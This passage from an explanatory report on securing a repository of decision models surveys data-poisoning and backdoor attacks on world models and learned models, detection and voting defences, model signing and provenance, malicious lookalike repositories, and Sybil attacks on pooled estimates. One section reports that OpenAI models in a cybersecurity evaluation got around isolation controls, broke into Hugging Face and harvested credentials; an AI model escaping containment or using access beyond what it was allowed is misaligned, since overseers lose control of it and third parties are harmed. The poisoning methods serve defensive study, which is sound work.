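Two sets of experiments from 2026 tested models closer to those a repository of decision models would hold. SWAAP, presented in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, attacks agents that keep updating a world model with new experience. In the main experiments, the agent controlled a simulated body or robot arm. It planned by simulating 512 sequences of three actions, then carried out the first action of the best sequence. Its world model had been trained on a million clean records, each consisting of a situation, an action and the outcome. The researchers altered the outcomes in up to 10% of 5,000 new records, then updated the model with all 5,000.

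SWAAP first searches for a world model that stays close to the true one but leads the planner into bad choices. It then adjusts the selected records so that ordinary training pushes the victim's model toward this one. For comparison, the researchers randomly altered the same share of records.

| Task | Score with clean model | After random alterations | After SWAAP | Prediction error, clean → SWAAP |
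|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "dog" running | 637 | 607 | 478 | 5.2% → 6.4% |
| Robot arm playing soccer | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 3.3% → 6.4% |
| Humanoid walking | 868 | 826 | 775 | 9.2% → 11.0% |
| Robot arm pushing an object | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 8.0% → 17.1% |
| "Cheetah" running | 838 | 830 | 806 | 2.6% → 3.6% |

The loss in score ranges from 25% for the dog to 4% for the cheetah, and on the pushing task random alterations did more harm than SWAAP. The dog is the clearest case of the danger because its model's prediction error rose by little more than one percentage point, so a reviewer who checked only predictive accuracy might have passed the model. On the pushing task the prediction error doubled, and someone monitoring the agent could have noticed, but only after it had begun acting on bad plans.

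The altered records were harder to detect than the altered model. In the dog's data, the average gap between the records and a clean model's predictions was 5.2%, compared with 5.1% before the attack, so a filter that rejects records far from the prediction has little difference to detect. The researchers also tried CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations along a sequence until the total looks suspicious. On the pushing task it scored 0.509, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.864 when the researchers made the poison cruder. A third defence, TRIM, removes the most deviant records during training. On the walking task it made the attack more damaging, and the researchers suspect that the poisoned records caused TRIM to remove clean ones.

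Nobody had adapted these standard defences to SWAAP, so a better detector may exist. The main experiments also assumed that the attacker knew the victim's weights, which is a strong assumption for a private model but not for one in an open repository, where anyone can download them. The attack weakened when the researchers added honest records while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed. SWAAP has no trigger, so honest records counteract it, as they do a false w in the river model.

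In the other set of experiments, the attacker left the world model unaltered. Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, studied developers who use a world model to generate more training material from real footage of robots, then train a robot's controller on the result. The attacker sells or uploads footage that looks safe and would be safe to train on directly, but it contains changes too faint for a person to see that make the world model generate harmful training material.

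The team trained controllers inside a world model for a simple navigation task, altering 5% of the starting images. Without the trigger, the poisoned controllers performed as well as clean ones, but when it appeared, they consistently headed for the bottom right corner and failed. The team says this is the first backdoor planted in such a controller solely by manipulating a world model's inputs.

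They also attacked Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a large model that generates video from an image and a written instruction. They wanted it to show a robot arm doing something dangerous, such as putting a toy bomb in a gift box, when the user had asked for something harmless. They tried each object 20 times under each condition. With a slightly unfamiliar camera angle and a vague instruction, the success rate ranged from 5% for a bottle of oil on a stove to 100% for a gun in the gift box. With a familiar angle and a specific instruction, the attack failed every time for six of the nine objects, and the highest success rate was 25%. Developers can therefore protect themselves somewhat by writing precise instructions, but the attacker who films the footage chooses the objects and the camera angle.

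The team could not carry this second attack through to a working robot controller because the generated videos were poor training material for any purpose. Objects appeared from nowhere, or the arm gripped them in impossible ways. That protection will disappear as video models improve. The filters the team tried on the generated videos were unreliable or useless. A check of the data alone would have passed the footage used in this attack, so a repository that accepts data for use with a world model should also inspect what the model produces from it.

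### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All the detectors described so far failed in particular experiments. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that improved detectors would still miss some backdoors, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount. It adds a component to the model that checks whether those details contain a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If they do, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. The bank can run as many test applications as it likes, but it would have to forge a signature to find even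 one on which the altered model differs from the original. Even after seeing some doctored applications, the bank could not doctor a new one itself.

A bank that examined the weights might notice the extra component. The paper's second construction prevents this for two simple kinds of network that consist partly of random numbers. The dishonest company uses the agreed training method and data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Even with all the weights and training data, the bank could not tell these numbers from honestly drawn ones without solving a problem that cryptographers consider intractable.

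The proofs assume that the attacker controls the training, or at least its random numbers, and that the tester is efficient, meaning that its running time doesn't grow too quickly with the size of the model. The result for testers who can read the weights covers only those two simple kinds of network, and the paper leaves open whether it extends to other popular ways of training. Most strangers who upload a backdoored model will use a cruder method, which a good test may find, but a clean test result can't prove that a stranger's model is safe.

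An attacker who can only contribute data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples, such as a false rise attached to a marked rainfall record. If training can pick up the trigger rule from 250 labelled examples, a defender with 250 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the victim's model, which never learns the backdoor. In experiments on four language models, attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret behind the trigger was simple, and both performed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

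However, the defender needs examples of the trigger at work, and a repository's operators have none if they have never observed the backdoor being triggered. A repository can rule out the attacks described in the 2022 proofs if it takes data and code from strangers but trains the model itself, using random numbers it generates. Accepting finished weights doesn't provide this protection, though signed records of the training run can partly make up for it.

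Another approach is to repair a model without first checking whether it has a backdoor. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. They build on an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers from 0 to 99, dropping any hundreds, and gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, possibly including 27 + 58. Instead of asking for that sum directly, the user picks a random number, say 41, and asks for 27 + 41, which gives 68. The user then asks for 58 − 41, which gives 17, and finally 68 + 17, which gives 85. If the faults are scattered at random, all three answers are correct about 61% of the time. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost certainly right.

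An attacker gains nothing by corrupting one input, because the user never asks about that input directly. The method makes no assumption about the suspect model that the user can't check. It carries over to learned models if the true relationship is close to something simple, such as a straight-line formula, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Flood damage that rises steadily with water depth might qualify, but a forecast in which rain, soil and snowmelt interact in complicated ways might not. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real systems.

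Simpler repairs are less dependable. A user might train the model a little further to disrupt the backdoor, but signature-based backdoors can survive that. Adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers works only if the user knows roughly how large a change the backdoor needs, and an attacker who expects the noise can plan around it.

### What a repository can check

Ordinary checks are still useful because most attackers are not cryptographers. The table lists four of these checks and the kind of attack that gets past each.

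| Check | What it can find | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the training data | Records far from what a trusted model or a neighbouring sensor would predict | False records that stay within normal error |
| Searching for a trigger | A short, fixed pattern that changes many outputs in the same way | A trigger that is a subtle rule or ordinary text, or a cryptographic backdoor |
| Testing behaviour | General degradation, and errors on the cases in the test | A trigger or target that the test does not contain |
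| Retraining from audited data | Nothing by itself, but it discards whatever someone hid in the old weights | Poison that the auditors missed |

Screening works best when it uses information the attacker doesn't control. SWAAP got past filters that compared records with a model's own predictions. Checking a river gauge against the one upstream may be more reliable, because someone who falsifies the first may not be able to falsify the second. Screening text is harder, because a poisoned document can read like an ordinary one.

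In a trigger search, a program looks for a small change that pushes many different inputs towards the same wrong output. The repository can block a trigger that is a single word, but if the trigger is a rule, such as a certain style of writing, an attacker can produce a new example for every one the repository blocks, so the defender has to recover the whole rule. Kaneko found that an existing search method supplied good enough examples to recover rules of up to moderate complexity, and that more complicated rules required more examples.

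Behavioural tests take little effort, and every repository should run them, but they offer little protection against a rare trigger. If a trigger occurs in one ordinary input in a million, a test on 100,000 ordinary inputs will miss it about 90% of the time. Testers are more likely to find a trigger if they concentrate on inputs where somebody would profit from a wrong answer. For a flood model, those are the conditions close to a town's flip point.

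Retraining is the most thorough of the four. A small flood forecaster takes little compute to retrain, whereas training Cosmos-Predict 2.5 took 4,096 high-end processors. The weak point of retraining is the audit, because reviewers who have to find 250 bad documents among hundreds of millions will probably miss some. A repository therefore also needs a way to train on data that may still contain some poison.

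### Voting among models trained on separate data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defense against poisoned data that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a repository's maintainers want a model that predicts whether a river will overflow tomorrow. They sort the training records into 51 groups by a fixed rule that depends only on each record's contents, so adding one record never moves another. They then train one model on each group and take a majority vote of the 51 predictions.

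Say 38 models vote for a flood and 13 against. Each record belongs to only one group, so inserting a false record can change at most one model's vote. Twelve false records can turn 38 to 13 into 26 to 25 at worst, and the answer is still a flood. A thirteenth could make it 25 to 26. In general, a result is sure to survive as many insertions or deletions as half the lead, rounded down. Here the lead is 25, so that number is 12. The tie-breaking rule can matter too, but 51 models can't tie on a yes-or-no question.

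Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because it amounts to deleting the old version from one group and adding the new one to another. The 38 to 13 result is therefore safe against only six altered records. The guarantee holds however the attacker designs the poisoned records. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data.

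The method reduces accuracy because each model sees only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories. With 50 groups, each model learned from about 1,000 pictures and was right 56% of the time. The vote was right 70% of the time, while ordinary networks trained on the whole set exceed 90%. For half of the test pictures, the vote was correct and guaranteed to stay correct if up to nine training pictures were inserted or deleted. With 250 groups, the vote's accuracy fell to 56%, and the guarantee for half of the test pictures fell to five insertions or deletions.

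Accuracy falls less on easier tasks. With 1,200 groups, the method classified 96% of handwritten digits correctly, and for half of the test images, the answer was guaranteed not to change if an attacker inserted or deleted up to 448 training images. The method also loses less accuracy if the attacker can change only the labels, because every model can then learn from all the unlabelled data. With 50 groups, that version classified 91% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and for half of them the answer was guaranteed against up to 25 changed labels. It might suit a repository that has trusted rainfall records but relies on volunteers to report which streets flooded.

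Computation is a smaller worry. Training the 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes on one graphics processor, or a minute and a half each, and a user with several processors could train them in parallel. However, each prediction requires running all 50 models.

For rare events, splitting the data may leave each model with too few examples. If a river's records contain 100 floods, each of 51 models will learn from about two. The guarantee also covers few insertions compared with the number of poisoned documents in the language-model experiments. Even a unanimous vote is only guaranteed to survive insertions up to half the number of models, so a guarantee against 250 poisoned documents would take at least 500 models. A repository could instead assign all of a contributor's records to the same model, so that each contributor could affect only one vote however many records they sent. This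 helps only if the repository can stop one person from opening many accounts.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the method's guarantees a little by using each record in several models in a planned way. Much larger gains may be impossible. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, this kind of voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the individual models learn from as few examples as possible. Further progress would then have to come mainly from models that need less data.

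The guarantee also requires an honest trainer. Someone who uploads 51 finished models can plant the same backdoor in all of them, and all 51 will then vote for the wrong answer.

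## Recording where a model came from and what has changed

To guard against a dishonest trainer, a user needs to know who made a model, what data and code they used, and whether anyone has changed the model since. A model's provenance is a record of these facts that outsiders can check. Most of the tools for keeping such a record come from ordinary software development.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

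A hash is a short code that changes when a file changes, so a user can check it to confirm that a model is the expected one. For the usual 64-character kind, there is no publicly known way to make a different file with the same hash. A user who saves the hash of a version that a reviewer approved can check any later download against it. A hash copied from the download page is much less useful, because anyone who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too.

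A digital signature ties the hash to a person. The hydrologist has two linked keys, one secret and one public. The hydrologist uses the secret key to turn the model's hash into a signature, and anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact hash. The landowner can copy the hydrologist's model and alter it, but can't sign the altered version as the hydrologist.

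Model authors can lose their secret keys or have them stolen, so Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes how an author logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived key, and how users verify the signature through Rekor, a public log.

The log is append-only, like the Gaia Network's record, and hashes expose any attempt to alter it. In a simple version, each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash. Changing entry 500 would then change every later hash, and anyone who had saved one of those hashes would find that it no longer matched. The hydrologist can also search the log for signatures that somebody else made in the hydrologist's name, which would reveal a stolen login.

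Rekor has a central operator. In the mailing-list discussion *Best practices for signature verifcation*, Josefsson (2026) doesn't see this as a major problem, because outside monitors and witnesses watch the log. Josefsson is more critical of how the newer signing tools handle public keys, and thinks their developers have given up on helping users find out which key belongs to whom. With Sigstore, the council has to know which login to expect, such as the hydrologist's university address, and has to learn this somewhere other than the page that offers the file.

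### From the hydrologist's computer to the council's agent

Suppose the hydrologist trains a learned model on decades of gauge readings, and the council's agent later uses it. With all the available tools in place, the model would go through these steps:

1. The hydrologist trains the model on a build service, a separate system that records the hashes of the data and code, the settings, and the hash of the finished model. The service signs this record, so the hydrologist can't quietly rewrite it.
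2. A signing tool on the hydrologist's computer hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest. The hydrologist signs the manifest, and the log gains an entry.
3. The repository hashes the uploaded files again and checks that the signer is the owner of the account. It also publishes a list of the model's components, such as its datasets, parent models and licences.
4. A reviewer approves one version. The council gives its agent the hash of that version and the identity of the signer it should accept.
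5. The agent hashes the files as they arrive, compares them with the approved version and checks the signature. If anything fails to match, it refuses to load the model.
6. Anyone who builds on the model repeats the checks and enters its hash in the record of the new model.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a build record should contain, and in-toto provides a format for signed statements about each stage of the work. CycloneDX and SPDX are formats for component lists. Signing follows the OpenSSF Model Signing specification. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) presented it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* on behalf of an industry group at the Open Source Security Foundation. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool that signs a model's folder with one command and verifies it against a claimed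 identity with another.

The checks need not slow the agent down. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) found that hashing a large model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas rereading the whole model afterwards adds up to 53%.

The manifest has to cover the whole folder. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers commonly sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out templates and settings that an attacker can then change. If the flood model's settings give rainfall in centimetres, an attacker could change the unit to inches and make every forecast wrong by a factor of about 2.5 without changing the weights. Signing the whole folder and checking the signature before use would prevent this, but publishers on open hosting sites rarely sign every file.

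Users also often run a converted copy of a model instead of the files its author signed. To make a large model fit on an ordinary computer, someone rounds its weights, often to about four bits each, and publishes the smaller version. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such copies on Hugging Face. None provided enough information for an outsider to rebuild the file exactly and confirm that it came from the original. By comparison, independent testers can rebuild over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux.

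Copies of models are hard to reproduce mostly because of poor record-keeping. The file format has no field for the software environment that produced the copy. In a trial on four of the repositories, the published information was not enough to reproduce any of the files in one common four-bit format. After Liu and Tsai supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact rounding recipe, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly. The person who made a copy could sign it, but a valid signature would only show who made the copy, not whether they had tampered with it. A repository can avoid the problem by making the copies itself and publishing the settings it used.

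### How many models have a usable record

Some large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all of its models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF reports that Google's hosting site Kaggle has also integrated the specification. Nobody appears to have published a 2026 count of signed models on Hugging Face, but *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found low signing rates there in 2023. Signing is also uncommon in ordinary software. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion public commits (saved changes to code), and notes that the signers tend to be unusually security-conscious.

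Signature checking lags behind signing. Kliukovkin found that users still had to set up signature checks on downloaded models by hand. A signature protects users only if it is checked, so a repository for AI agents should supply software that checks signatures by default.

Records of what went into a model are patchy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 99.6% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had a model card, the page that describes a model. However, the cards seldom disclosed in any standard way which other AI systems had shaped the model, for example by generating its training data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.9 million models on the site and found a named parent model for 29.6% and named training datasets for 7.1%. Some models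 have no parent, so the 29.6% figure makes the records look less complete than they are, but every learned model has training data.

More popular models have somewhat better records. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated component lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. About 39% of the lists named a dataset and 73% a licence. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, which overstates how complete the lists were, because every model got full marks for the fields that the format requires, such as a serial number and a version.

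### Lookalikes and abandoned names

On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in the Hugging Face repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The publisher had copied the description of OpenAI's real Privacy Filter model almost word for word, but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that fetched the program had a name suggesting that it checked the files' integrity.

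According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says both numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns, so the download count does not reliably show how many victims there were. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

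The impostor could not have signed the files as OpenAI, but it could have signed them as Open-OSS, and a tool that reported only "valid signature" would have passed them. The check works only if the user specifies in advance that the signer must be OpenAI. A landowner who publishes a flood model under a name one letter away from the hydrologist's would rely on the council's agent failing to specify the hydrologist as the required signer.

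An attacker may also be able to take over a model's genuine name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that when an author deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register the account name again and upload a different model at the old address. Programs that requested the model by name would then download the new one. If the author had only deleted the account, those programs would first have stopped working, which might have alerted someone. But if the author had first transferred the model to a new account, Hugging Face redirected requests there, so users noticed nothing before an attacker registered the old name and broke the redirection.

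Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that offered Hugging Face models to their own customers. On each service they registered an abandoned name, uploaded a model containing their own code, and gained access to the machine that ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names anyone could claim. After their report, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors had disappeared and blocking their deployment.

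Users can prevent this by requesting a particular version by its hash, or by keeping their own copy. Checking for the original author's signature would work too. A new repository can prevent it even more simply by never reissuing a name.

### Files that run code on loading

Many learned models come as pickle files. Pickle is a format from the programming language Python that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can run any command on the user's computer, so a model file can take over the machine before the model makes any predictions.

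Scanners that look for dangerous instructions can miss attacks, and some tools flag harmless files. In the talk *The AI Odyssey*, Red Hat engineer Sharma cites a July 2026 attack that evaded ten scanners 63% of the time. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) found that a set of malware-detection rules flagged about 7% of the Hugging Face repositories scanned, but 83% of the matches came from a rule that recognises a 3D graphics format.

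A safer approach is to use a format that cannot store instructions, such as safetensors. A safetensors file holds only arrays of numbers with their names and sizes, so the loading program copies the numbers into memory and runs nothing from the file. Sharma reports that the format joined the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees a widely used machine-learning toolkit, in April 2026 and is now the officially recommended way to distribute models.

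Safetensors can't stop a user from running a separate script in the same folder, which is how the fake OpenAI repository did its damage. It also doesn't protect against false parameters or poisoned weights. A file loads normally whether it gives the chance of a flood as 0.01 or 0.02, because both are valid numbers and the loading program has no data about the river to check them against. The council could load the file without harming its computer and still build the wrong wall because a number in the file was false.

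### Trusting the author's signature over the host

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They then broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they got in through a malicious dataset, which ran code on one of the company's data-processing machines. From there they collected passwords and access keys and spread to several internal systems over a weekend.

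Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models or datasets, and verified that its published software was clean. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a summary of Hugging Face's later technical timeline, adds that the agents had obtained some write permissions, although the company found no unauthorised software change that had reached users. OpenAI assessed that its models were looking for solutions to the evaluation. An intruder who wanted to bias a flood model would have tried to use write access to alter the model or its data.

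An intruder who controls a hosting site can replace a model, the hash displayed beside it and the author's profile page, leaving no inconsistency on the site. But the intruder can't forge the author's signature if the signing key is kept on another computer, so an agent that checks for that signature will reject the replacement.

Automatic signing can weaken this protection. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle that signs models automatically during upload, which should lead many more authors to sign. But if the host's systems can sign on an author's behalf, an intruder in those systems may be able to do so too. A repository that trains models itself has the same problem, and should keep the machine that signs them separate from the public site.

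### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the contents are true, so Sharma's slides go too far in summing up the case for signing as "Signed = Trusted". The landowner can publish the model with the 1% flood chance under his or her real name and sign it, and every check will pass. A signature also doesn't show whether a trusted author has turned hostile or whether a version is current. An intruder could pass off an old signed version with a known error as current unless the agent also checks for a newer one.

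A signature does not reveal corruption that occurred before signing, as an experiment in *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) shows. One AI agent wrote a list of requirements, which the system signed and passed to other agents. When researchers planted a false line in the material used to write the list, the share of runs ending in an unsafe action rose from 11.1% to 63.9% for one model. The signed list contained the corruption in all 23 of those unsafe runs. Google (2025) recommends checking a model's signature at upload, at deployment and before further training, but this protection also relies on the training system being sound.

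Build records and component lists have a similar limit. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against automatically treating them as proof that a system is safe or meets its requirements. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) adds that SLSA and Sigstore largely don't cover where training data came from, and that subtle backdoors may need separate tests. An author can also leave things out, so a signed list of four datasets doesn't rule out a fifth unless a build service outside the author's control compiled the list.

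Provenance records can also endanger honest contributors. Suppose an employee of a dam operator knows that the company's published flood estimates are too low. If the employee signs a corrected model through an ordinary login, their identity could end up in a public log that nobody can erase. Signing with a key that has no name attached is safer. Users can still tell that two models come from the same person, but not who that person is or whom they work for. A repository could instead verify identities privately and publish only pseudonyms, but it would then hold a list of names that an intruder could steal or a court could demand.

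### A minimum record for a decision model

The formats above describe files and software better than they describe the reasoning behind an estimate. A repository of decision models should therefore ask for a few more details and have the author sign them along with the model. The examples in the table are invented.

| Entry | What it should contain | Example for the flood model |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The signer's identity or pseudonym, and any stake in the result | A hydrologist with a university login who owns no land near the river |
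| Data versions | The source, date and hash of each dataset, with a copy in the repository | Gauge readings for 1975 to 2025, downloaded on 3 March 2026 |
| Assumptions | Each number or choice that does not come from the data, with a reason and a defensible range | The wall prevents 70% of the damage (range 50% to 85%), based on similar walls |
| Parent models | The hash and signer of every model it imports or adapts | Version 3 of a regional rainfall model |
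| Tests | Who ran them, on what data, and the results, including failures | Trained on data up to 2015; predicted two of the three floods since |
| Changes | What changed, who changed it, why, and the effect on the output | Yearly flood chance raised from 1.8% to 2% after a gauge correction; benefit of the wall up 11% |

The repository can fill in the hashes and dates automatically and test some of the author's claims. If the landowner uploads the altered model and leaves the parent entry blank, a comparison with existing models will show that it differs from the hydrologist's only in the flood chance. The repository can then add the missing parent and display the change from 2% to 1% at the top of the page, where the council's agent will find it before using the model. Complete parent entries also make it possible to trace who has used a model that turns out to be false.

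## Deciding how much weight each contributor gets

Even with a complete record, the council must decide how to use the models when the repository holds several of the same river. If the agent takes the top search result, whoever controls the ranking can determine the advice. The agent can instead pool the models, combining their estimates into one so that no single model determines the result. How much protection this gives depends on the rule for combining the estimates.

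### Pooling five estimates

For example, the $4 million barrier is worth building if the chance of a flood is at least 8%. Five models each estimate the chance at 10%, and an attacker who wants to stop the barrier from being built controls one or more of them.

With a plain mean, one false model is not enough. The four honest estimates add up to 40%, so even if the attacker reports zero, the mean is 40 / 5 = 8% and the barrier still breaks even. An attacker with two models succeeds by reporting less than 5% in both. With a median, the middle value when the estimates are sorted, the attacker needs three models below 8%.

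Some forecasters average log-odds instead. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, and averaging the logarithms of five odds is equivalent to multiplying the odds and taking the fifth root. One attacker is enough to distort this average. If four contributors report 10%, a report of 3% from the fifth lowers the pooled chance to 7.9%, and a report of one in a million lowers it to about 1%. A report of zero makes the pooled chance zero, whatever the other four report.

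The mean holds up well in this example partly because the honest estimates are close to zero, so a liar can't go much lower. A company that sells barriers would have more room to push the estimate up. If all five models estimate 6%, the company can push the mean above 8% by raising one estimate to just over 16%. Under the log-odds rule it would have to raise that estimate to about 23%, and under the median it would still need three models.

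Robust rules lose some accuracy when every contributor is honest. Suppose three models use an old rainfall record and estimate 6%, while two use newer data and estimate 20%. The median is 6%, so the town doesn't build, although the mean is 11.6% and the log-odds rule gives 9.9%. The two better-informed modellers have no effect because the median can't distinguish them from two attackers. Even without such a split, if honest errors follow a bell curve, the median of five models is only about as accurate as the mean of three or four.

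| Rule | What it takes to bring five estimates of 10% below 8% | What it loses when everyone is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Two models below 5% | A typing error of 90% for 9% lifts the result to about 26%; a well-founded 0.01% counts almost the same as 1% |
| Trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest | Two models below 4% | The most extreme estimate on each side, even if it is the best one |
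| Median | Three models below 8% | The knowledge of any minority |
| Average of log-odds | One model at about 3% | Everything the others know, if one overconfident author enters zero |

The median or the trimmed mean looks like the better default for a public repository, with the individual estimates displayed beside the result. A gap like the one between 6% and 20% is a reason to find out what the two groups of modellers did differently, since pooling the estimates won't reveal that.

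These counts also hold only if the five models are separate sources. If three of them import the same regional rainfall model, someone who alters that component moves three estimates at once and controls the median. An agent can find the shared component in the parent entries of a provenance record and give the three models one vote between them.

### Contributors who may not exist

The landowner can also add new models without changing the existing ones. If five honest models estimate 10%, adding two that estimate zero lowers the mean to 50 / 7 = 7.1%, and adding six lowers the median to zero. Opening six accounts may take an hour. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many false identities to gain undue influence, and it defeats any rule that counts contributors.

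Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, proved in 2002 that a system with no central authority can't prevent this under realistic conditions. Such a system has only two ways to check newcomers. It can set each of them a task that one party could not do twice at once, such as a computational puzzle, or it can let existing members vouch for them. Four short proofs show how these checks fail:

- The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer, so someone with 100 times as much computing power can pass as 100 people.
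- Unless everyone solves a puzzle at the same moment, one computer can solve them in turn for any number of accounts.
- If five members are enough to vouch for a newcomer, an attacker who gets five accounts accepted can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others.
- If members check newcomers at different times, an attacker with one ordinary computer can present a different identity to each group of five. Among 1,000 honest members that yields 200 accounts, all with honest vouchers.

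Most repositories have an operator who can serve as the central authority, so Douceur's result doesn't rule out a safe repository. It does mean the operator has to check identities or rely on somebody who does. A site that asks for a phone number relies on phone companies to make numbers hard to get in bulk, and Douceur warns that an unrelated change to an outside system can remove this kind of protection without anyone noticing. A Web-like network such as Gaia would be more exposed unless somebody took on the job of checking identities.

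*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the papers it covered either recommended trusted certification or offered no solution, and it notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person receives only one certificate. Other defences examine connections between accounts, assuming that false accounts struggle to form links with honest users. According to Schonebeck, Snook and Yu in *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure*, methods that rely on this assumption miss a simple kind of attack that has already occurred on real sites.

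### The price of a new name

False accounts also weaken punishment, because someone with a ruined reputation can start again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick, in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this as a game in which many players are repeatedly matched at random and can change their names whenever they like. Cooperation survives if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning established players treat them badly until they have built up a record.

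Suppose a consultant can make $300 by publishing one slanted model, and an account in good standing brings in $100 a month in referrals. If a new account brings in as much as an old one, the consultant loses nothing by lying and opening another. If new accounts bring in nothing for the first six months, replacing one costs $600, which is more than the $300 gained by lying. Every honest newcomer also loses $600, which is the social cost in the paper's title.

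Dues-paying burdens honest people, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no other convention can sustain much more cooperation, provided that there are many players, they leave the game eventually, and they occasionally make mistakes. The mistakes matter because a community that never forgave a bad act would eventually exclude honest people too.

They discuss two ways to change the game itself. An entry fee allows established players to trust newcomers at once, but it keeps out people who would gain little from taking part. A trusted body could instead give each person one free pseudonym that they can never replace, using encryption so that even that body doesn't know which pseudonym belongs to whom. This would suit the dam operator's employee who wants to correct a flood estimate without being named, but someone would still have to check that each person requests only one pseudonym.

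### Choosing who may enter

A repository has four main options, and each keeps out some people whom it would like to have.

| Entry rule | What a false account costs | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Open entry | Almost nothing | Nobody at first, though experts may leave if fake accounts keep outvoting them |
| Verified identity | Another person's documents, borrowed, bought or forged | Whistleblowers, and people whose papers the site can't check |
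| Deposit | Money that the owner forfeits if caught | Students, volunteers and people in poorer countries |
| Probation | Weeks or months of acceptable work | People with a single correction to offer |

Deposits deter cheating better when less money is at stake. If the landowner has six accounts and $1 million at stake, a $200 deposit on each account adds at most $1,200 to the landowner's costs. To add $100,000, the repository would have to ask for nearly $17,000 per account, and hardly any volunteer would pay that. Someone also has to decide when a model is false enough for its contributor to lose the deposit, and honest contributors with unpopular models would have reason to worry about who makes that decision.

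The harm done by probation is harder to see because it falls on people who never come back. *Newcomers and Hazing*, a set of lecture slides on online communities, reports that 68% of newcomers to Usenet discussion groups never appeared again, and that 60% of registered Wikipedia editors made no further edit after their first 24 hours. Many would have left anyway. But a newcomer who knows that the river gauge was moved in 1998 may have only that fact to contribute, and may not spend three months on probation to have it counted.

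A repository can avoid much of this by letting anyone publish a model or comment under a pseudonym, but giving new accounts no weight in pooled estimates and no power to change a component that other models import. Operators could ask for verified identity only when an account gains that power. A reviewer could still act on the comment about the gauge, because the agency's records confirm it. This keeps the most useful part of openness, since people can check such evidence without knowing who supplied it.

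### Passing trust along a network

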